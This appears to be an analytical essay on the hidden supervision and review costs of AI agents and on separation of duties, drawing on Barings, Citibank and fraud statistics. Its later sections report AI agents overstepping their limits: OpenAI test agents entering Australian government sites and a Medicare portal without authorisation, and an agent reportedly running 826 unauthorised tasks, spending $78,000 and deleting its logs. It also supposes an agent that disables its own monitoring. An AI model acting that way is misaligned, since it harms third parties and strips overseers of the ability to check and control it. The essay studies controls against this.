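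Questions from agents also vary in how long they take to answer. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, estimates that a question takes ten minutes if the user has to open three tabs to answer it, and ten seconds if the agent supplies the options and a recommendation. At twelve questions a day, that adds up to two hours or two minutes. These are his round numbers, not measurements, and his company sells software for handling such requests. He also leaves out that someone who picks the recommended option without opening the tabs is relying on the agent's judgment, much as people relied on the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface.

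The agents are poor at ranking their questions by urgency. An engineer at Anthropic compared them to small children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. The engineer therefore has to spend time on every question to find out whether it is urgent.

### Managing agents as a separate kind of work

Employees at Anthropic built tools to manage their agents, an activity Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest in the infrastructure group, where it reached 29%.

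These figures come from an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of a sample of 2,000 chats. It counted a chat as meta-work if the employee was writing reusable instructions, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, or documenting how to work with them. The rise is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the classifier could easily misclassify individual chats, because a summary such as "review the reconciliation script" might mean doing the job itself or supervising an agent doing it.

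The 22% is a share of sessions, which vary in length, so it doesn't measure the share of working time spent on supervision. It also excludes the most ordinary supervision, in which someone reads an agent's answer, finds a mistake and asks for a correction, because that happens inside a session about the task itself. Supervision in total could take far more than 22% of working time.

Some meta-work can save time on later jobs. Fortin reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents at Anthropic grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, or roughly two and a half per employee. The time spent writing an instruction is part of the specification cost, S, but it is spent once for many jobs. If an instruction takes half an hour to write and each use saves a one-minute answer, it takes thirty uses to recover the writing time.

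Instructions and documents also go out of date, which can create extra work for people other than the agent's user. One employee's name stayed on an old document about company merchandise, and agents kept sending that person requests for T-shirts and mugs for months after someone else had taken over the job. The people whose agents sent the requests saw none of this extra work.

### More output, but at what cost

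Engineers at Anthropic were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) per person as in December 2025. Output per person also rose for lawyers, sales staff and the accounts payable clerks who process invoices. One account executive estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of their routine work. But the company tripled in size over the year and its revenue rose sharply, so clerks may have processed more invoices partly because more arrived.

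Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the agents by comparing 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers compared each adopter's change in output after that month with the change among the others over the same period. This removes lasting differences between people, such as one engineer always being faster, and anything that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose markedly after adoption. But the comparison can't remove the effect of something else that changed for one engineer at the time of adoption. If she took up agents because she had just inherited a project full of routine code, her output would have risen anyway. The researchers caution that adoption was not random and that more code need not mean better code.

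To check quality, they compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote, matched by person, month and directory. Employees deleted or reverted the two kinds equally often within 90 days. That is somewhat reassuring, but somebody has to notice a fault before deleting it. If people look less closely at the agents' code, it could contain more undetected errors despite the equal deletion rates.

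Even a solid estimate of extra output leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing it. Suppose an engineer used to finish ten changes in a 40-hour week, and a colleague spent an hour reviewing each one, for a total of five hours per change. With agents, she finishes twenty changes a week, at two hours each. If the review still takes an hour, the total falls to three hours, a saving of 40%. If the review takes two hours because she no longer knows the code well enough to explain it, the saving is 20%. If it takes three hours, there is no saving, even though her productivity measured by commits has doubled.

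### What users of Claude Code leave to the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much broader group than staff at an AI company, who are unusual users. It draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. AI classifiers, rather than researchers, read the transcripts.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In a typical session they sent about four prompts, and each set off around ten actions. Approving all forty actions individually would be slow, so most coding agents let users list the commands and tools that need no permission. Fortin suggests that before writing such a list, people should tally for one day how often they answer anything but yes. The tally is a good way to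 find approvals that only add delay, but it should not be the only test, because a payment request that she has approved two hundred times in a row may still be worth stopping for.

Each prompt produced an average of 2,400 words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take nearly ten minutes, or 38 minutes for a session of four prompts. An expert's prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

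Experts' prompts led agents to do more work in every kind of task and at every level of task value, but the gap is much smaller after adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. With those adjustments, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or about 40% more actions and 60% more output from novice to expert. Without them, experts' prompts led to more than twice as many actions and more than five times as much output as novices' prompts.

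Expertise here means knowledge of the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she can say exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

| Outcome of the session | Novice | Intermediate and above |
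|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Given up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

A success counts as verified only if there is hard evidence that the work was right, such as a passing test, a commit, or the user's own confirmation. The gap between the first two rows shows that a single success rate, q, can mislead. For an intermediate user, the rate is about 30% or about 90%, depending on the standard. Neither figure is the q of an agent working alone, because a person was there correcting it throughout, and that person's time must be included in the total time spent on the task.

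The link between expertise and success is believable but partly built into the method. The classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look less expert. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended, so one in which the user thanked the agent for a faulty reconciliation may count as a verified success.

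### The Codex repository

Epoch AI tried to estimate H directly. It took 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to make each one without AI. It then took the median estimate for each change and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more |
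|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the spring of 2026, about 8% of working days contained more work than anyone could do by hand in 24 hours. Epoch AI's headline comparison, a rise from 2% to 8%, is weak because the 2% represents only two of 101 days. The rise from the second half of 2025 is steeper and based on more data.

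The hours are also uncertain, since the highest of the three estimates for the typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. If the models overestimate by a factor of two, a 24-hour day represents 12 hours of work by hand, which is still a long day. Epoch AI calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. The same problem applies to the bookkeeper's $600 analyses, which were worth $80 each.

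The estimates also omit supervision. Epoch AI told the models not to count time spent waiting for review, and it had no record of how long contributors worked on each change or how long their colleagues took to check it. A day's output estimated at 30 hours of work might have taken its author eight hours and three reviewers two hours each. That would still save 16 hours, but fewer than the 22 suggested by the author's time alone.

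### When the checking falls to somebody else

In most software teams, one person writes a change and another reviews it. An agent speeds up writing much more than reviewing. If engineers each spent four hours a week reviewing colleagues' work and the number of changes rose fivefold, as the number of commits per engineer did at Anthropic, they would need twenty hours a week to review them all with the same care. They would have to write less themselves, review less carefully, or pass reviews to an AI.

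When changes arrive faster than a team can review them, a queue forms, and it can grow quickly even when the mismatch is small. A team that receives twelve changes a day and reviews ten has forty waiting after four working weeks, so each new change waits four days. By then, its author has forgotten the details and other changes have altered the code around it. Fortin advises starting no new work until the queue has drained. Few managers will like leaving agents idle, but in this example more agents would only lengthen the queue.

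The person who decides to delegate often sees only the effect on his own time. Suppose a developer saves 45 minutes by passing on an agent's code without reading it, and his colleague needs 30 minutes longer than usual to review it. The firm gains 15 minutes. If the rules require two reviewers and each needs the extra 30 minutes, the firm loses 15 minutes, but the developer still reports saving 45. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker delegates too much because the employer bears most of the loss from errors. In this example, the developer delegates too much because his colleagues bear most of the review time, R, and this can happen even if they catch every error.

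An agent's mistakes can take up the time of people outside the firm. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent emails ten suppliers about discrepancies that turn out to be its own misreadings, and each supplier spends ten minutes looking into it. Together they spend 100 minutes on a job that used to take her 60, and neither her time log nor the agent's would include those 100 minutes.

In a worked example from banking, the consultancy McKinsey puts human review at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of one task that an agent performs. The result depends on the wage, review time and computing price used. The bookkeeper's assumed costs also put review at 75%, or $15 of $20, which mainly shows how easily reasonable assumptions produce such a figure. The share does indicate where savings are possible: on a task with a variable cost of $10, halving the cost of review would save at least $3.50, while halving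 all other costs would save at most $1.50. The share can't settle whether to delegate, because review could be three-quarters of a cost that is far below H or far above it.

### What workers report

Surveys can capture effort that logs miss, such as the effort of switching between agents. But they have other weaknesses, and the sponsors of surveys on this subject are mostly companies with products to sell.

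In an August 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that employees used Claude constantly but generally supervised it and checked its work, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, engineers said they delegated jobs that were boring, that mattered little, or whose results they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness". Records of supervision time therefore cover jobs that were delegated because somebody expected them to be quick to check. An employer who measured R on those jobs and applied it to the rest of the work would underestimate R for that work.

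By April 2026, Anthropic's employees were often describing managing Claudes instead of doing the work themselves when asked an open question about how AI had changed their daily work. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a commentary that quotes the study at length, reports that this theme appeared in 20% of the answers, and rightly adds that this does not mean 20% of the staff. People who feel strongly are more likely to answer an open question. The figure's closeness to the 22% for meta-work is a coincidence, because the meta-work figure is a share of sessions.

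Outside the AI companies, "botsitting" has become a popular name for this work. rawveg's essay *Botsitting*, which calls it the unpaid labour behind every AI productivity claim, draws on a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. A random sample of that size would put a percentage within about 1.3 points of the true one. But a large sample doesn't show whether people can accurately report how long they spent supervising, which is a harder problem. When the bookkeeper corrects a wrong match, she may think of it as botsitting or as bookkeeping, and she didn't time it either way. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

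Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often said that the most valuable uses involved reorganising roles around the AI. The sample probably overrepresents satisfied customers, and would not include companies that tried agents and gave them up. The point about reorganising is still a fair objection to timing one task at a time, because a firm that gives all its checking to two specialists may get a lower R than any of its employees could achieve alone.

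Anthropic's logs include agents that are idle most of the day, while its employees describe having no attention left. Both can be true, as the example of the bookkeeper with five agents shows, because agents can sit idle while the person supervising them has no attention to spare. The gap between output and hiring is harder to explain. Commits per engineer rose fivefold, yet only about a fifth of software managers in the April survey reported hiring less because of AI. The company's growth explains some of this gap. Commits may also be worth less than before, or reviewing them may take up some of the time the agents saved.

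Heavy use is not evidence that delegation saves time. One employee told the researchers of constant pressure to move fast and "use Claude for everything". People under such pressure will delegate some jobs they could have done faster by hand, and those jobs will look the same in the logs as the rest.

None of these records or surveys contains H, because nobody did the same work without an agent. Epoch AI only has estimates of it from models, and the 74 Anthropic engineers who had not adopted agents can be compared with adopters on output but not on cost. An employer could measure H by picking a few routine jobs at random each month and having people do them by hand, while a matching set is done with agents. It would time everyone involved in both sets, including reviewers. The employer would have to choose the jobs, since many developers in METR's study held back the ones they didn't want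 to do without AI.

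## Cases in which a separation of duties failed or was missing

Timed experiments and work logs mostly cover ordinary days and rarely include an error that costs more than years of checking. The best evidence on such errors therefore comes from detailed accounts of failures, which give real values for the loss, L, and often show how little the missing check would have cost.

### Barings: one man in two jobs

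Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson both trade futures on the exchange in Singapore and manage the back office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid losing trades in an error account numbered 88888, and the staff who kept the records reported to him. The London office kept sending him money for the deposits the exchange required, without checking his requests against clients' positions.

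Administrators took over Barings' parent company on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* reports a loss of £827 million the next day and £927 million once all the positions were closed. So the last £100 million was lost after the bank had discovered the problem.

The official inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). It blamed the losses on unauthorised and concealed trading, and the failure to notice them on poor controls and confused management. Lord Eatwell, opening a House of Lords debate on the report, spoke of "a total management failure" (Hansard, 1995). *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* adds that reporting lines were so unclear that nobody was plainly responsible for supervising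 Leeson.

In 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that its trader Nick Leeson could start a transaction and then have it settled and recorded as he wished. They recommended that he give up several back-office duties, but he still had them when the bank collapsed. More than half of the losses came in 1995, so acting on the advice by the end of 1994 could have prevented them. A monthly reconciliation might have come too late to prevent much of the loss, because about a quarter of it came on a single day.

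If an experienced settlement manager had cost £100,000 a year, a generous salary for 1995, the £927 million Barings lost would have paid for 9,270 years of that person's work. This comparison overstates the value of hiring one, because Barings didn't know in advance that Singapore was the office to worry about. If it had needed such a manager in each of fifty offices, they would have cost £5 million a year, and the loss would have covered that for 185 years. Hiring them would still have been worthwhile if it prevented one such collapse a century. An office with few staff and routine work can still need a separate settlement manager, because it may be able to lose the whole bank's money, as Leeson's could.

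### Citibank: three approvals and one misunderstanding

Unlike Barings, Citibank divided the duties among three people. It was the agent for a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent the outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money.

The federal district court in New York described what happened in its February 2021 judgment. Staff had entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, intending to divert the principal to an internal account, which required filling in three fields in the software. A contractor in India filled in one, a second contractor checked the entry, and a senior manager in Delaware approved it. All three people believed that one field was enough, contrary to the bank's manual. An on-screen warning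 showed that money would leave the bank, but not how much.

None of the three people who approved the payment stood to gain, so this was a correlated error rather than collusion. A fourth colleague with the same training would probably have approved it too. The total about to leave the bank was more than a hundred times the interest due, so a simple program, or a person who had never seen the software, could have caught the mistake by comparing the two amounts.

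Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that ruling on 8 September 2022. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the court found the lenders had enough warning signs to suspect a mistake. Revlon's finances looked so weak that its debt traded at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, which made a full early repayment very odd. In December 2022, Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

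The bank had been without the $500 million for 28 months. At 3% interest a year, that cost it about $35 million, plus legal fees. Paying someone $60 an hour to compare the two totals for five minutes would have cost $5. If this check caught 80% of such mistakes, it would pay for itself as long as more than one payment in 5.6 million went wrong this way.

Mistakes on this scale are rare, though. Dickinson Law counts five mistaken wires of hundreds of millions of dollars each that had become public since 2014. If each cost a bank $35 million, preventing four out of five would save banks a total of about $17.5 million a year. That would pay for 3.5 million extra checks, far too few to cover every wire transfer. A bank would have to reserve the check for its largest payments or automate it.

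### Theft with and without accomplices

Barings and Citibank became famous because they were extreme. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects more typical cases by asking its members about frauds they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded their own employers.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Average loss |
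|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 |

The averages are far above the medians because a few frauds are enormous, even though the averages limit the influence of the most extreme cases. The median loss across all cases with accomplices was $224,000, four times the median for people who acted alone.

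ACFE suggests, plausibly, that people working together can get around controls more easily. But large thefts may also need more people, and investigators probably search harder for accomplices when more money is missing. Many accomplices work outside the firm. Median losses were $200,000 when the accomplice was another employee, $240,000 when it was a supplier, and $372,000 when it was a customer. Dividing duties among the staff offers less protection if the office manager's accomplice works for the company that sends the invoices.

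Separating duties can reduce losses even though 49% of cases involved accomplices. It is meant to make thieves look for accomplices, and many won't find one. Suppose a hundred employees would each steal the average $696,000 if they could do it alone, for a total of about $70 million. With their duties separated, twenty of them find an accomplice and steal $2.3 million each, roughly the average for frauds with accomplices. The total falls to $46 million, although each remaining fraud is more than three times as large. On these averages, separation reduces losses as long as fewer than about 30% of would-be thieves find an accomplice.

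Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the investigators' cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13%, account reconciliation 5%, automated monitoring 3%, and external audit 2%. A clerk can notice that the treasurer has a new sports car even though nobody pays her to check for fraud. If an agent takes over her job, the firm loses that informal check, and the agent's low fee won't reflect the loss.

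Formal checks tended to find frauds earlier, which limits the loss when the thief takes money regularly. Frauds found through reconciliation had typically lasted eight months, compared with twelve for those exposed by a tip and eighteen for those found by an external auditor.

### The frauds nobody found

These figures cover only frauds that somebody detected and a certified examiner investigated. The missing cases could raise or lower the share that involves collusion. Accomplices may be better at hiding a theft, but each additional person might also confess or talk. If frauds with accomplices were half as likely to come to light as solo frauds, their true share would be about 66% instead of 49%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 32%.

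Differences in detection can also distort comparisons between firms. The median loss was $84,000 at organisations where managers reviewed accounts and transactions, and $186,000 at those where they didn't. Suppose two firms each suffer three frauds, of $20,000, $80,000 and $300,000. The firm with management review finds all three, so its median is $80,000. The other misses the smallest, so its median is $190,000. The review seems to have more than halved the typical loss, though both firms lost the same amount and the review only uncovered one more small theft. Real reviews probably reduce losses by stopping frauds earlier, but we can't tell by how much from the two medians.

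Similarly, the median loss was $65,000 where employers rotated jobs or required holidays and $128,000 where they did neither. ACFE compares eighteen controls in this way, but segregation of duties isn't one of them. As in the survey GAO cites, investigators blamed about a third of the frauds chiefly on a lack of internal controls. They make that judgment after the fraud, when it is easy to name a control that would have stopped it but hard to say how many others the firm would also have needed to pay for.

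### OpenAI's agents on Australian government websites

In June 2026, models that OpenAI was training and testing accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that one agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

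An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice, and did so only while reviewing old records after its models had breached another company, Hugging Face, in July. It then took almost four more weeks to tell the government, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

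The agent's runs left records, but nobody checked them in time. An independent comparison of where the agent went with where it had permission to go would have served the same purpose as matching the ledger to the bank statement. A barrier between test runs and outside systems would have been better, because a comparison can only find a break-in after it has happened. OpenAI also controlled the records and decided when to disclose their contents, so the Australian government depended on the company to report its own agent.

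Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's late review of its agents covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. On 29 September the company found that its agents had also taken bushfire data without authorisation from a New South Wales website in June. This was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notification.

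An earlier check would have cost a lot too. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its riskiest work with a system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Suppose the review of old records costs $50 million. The same money would pay for a year of monitoring on about $685,000 worth of computing a day. If the riskiest work uses more than that, a year of monitoring costs more than the review, and the other harm it prevents has to justify it.

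That harm is hard to price. Coker notes that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response, and The Straits Times reports that the company has promised money for better cyber defences and a local response task force. The cost of the investigation is easier to measure than the damage to the government's trust in OpenAI, and it falls on the company that could have prevented the breach. Australian officials also spent time investigating their own systems, and OpenAI's daily figure doesn't include that time.

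A 20% surcharge would also matter to smaller users. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents each day, and monitoring them at that rate would cost $480, which is what the bookkeeper earns in eight hours. But an agent that drafts a memo needs less monitoring than one that looks for security flaws.

### Agents that could change their own limits

Duties are also not separated when an agent can interfere with its own monitoring. Suppose a firm asks an agent to make its servers run faster, and the agent switches off the program that records its actions because that program uses computing time. The servers run faster, but nobody can check what else the agent did.

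Bank staff who send wires must not create user accounts, and similarly, an agent should not have permission to change the system that monitors it. Having a person make every change to the monitoring costs $500 a month, assuming twenty changes a month at ten minutes each and $150 an hour. The agents will sometimes have to wait, and somebody will complain, but $500 is a small amount to pay to keep a monitor that costs far more to run.

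One reported case directly involves money, but the evidence for it is thin. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, says that a coding agent turned one request into 826 unauthorised tasks on 10 July. The agent reportedly switched to more expensive models, used an estimated $78,000 worth of computing, and deleted most of its logs. If this is right, the agent could authorise spending, carry it out, and erase the record, three duties that a bank would give to different people.

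The tasks cost an average of about $94 each. A $500 spending cap, which takes minutes to set, would have stopped the agent during the sixth task. A cap doesn't depend on judging whether a task is sensible, so it works even when the agent and its monitor share a misunderstanding. Its main cost is the time spent releasing legitimate jobs that reach the limit. If ten such jobs a month take the bookkeeper five minutes each to release, that is 50 minutes, or $50 of the bookkeeper's time.

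### The checks that worked

A more ordinary payment error would probably never become public. If the bookkeeper's agent pays a $4,800 invoice twice and she approves both payments, her firm asks the supplier for a refund and has no reason to tell anyone else. The sums reported in the news or in court cases are therefore a poor guide to L for everyday work, and someone who based L for an invoice batch on the Citibank case would check far too much.

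Successful checks get even less publicity. When a checker notices an extra zero and sends a payment back, the maker corrects it and there is no loss to report. Published cases can show that three people with the same training may approve the same mistake, but not how often that happens. Suppose newspapers report ten failures at firms with dual control and ten at firms without it. If 100,000 firms use dual control and 100 don't, the failure rates are one in 10,000 and one in ten, even though the number of reported failures is the same.

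A firm can find some of the successes that such cases leave out by counting the payments its second approver sends back. If she checks 8,000 payments a year at $5 each and correctly stops 40, the firm spends $1,000 for each error she catches. The check is worthwhile if those errors would have cost more than that on average, which the firm can estimate from the 40 payments. To learn how many errors she missed, the firm would still have to recheck a sample of the payments she approved, preferably using someone who learned the job elsewhere.
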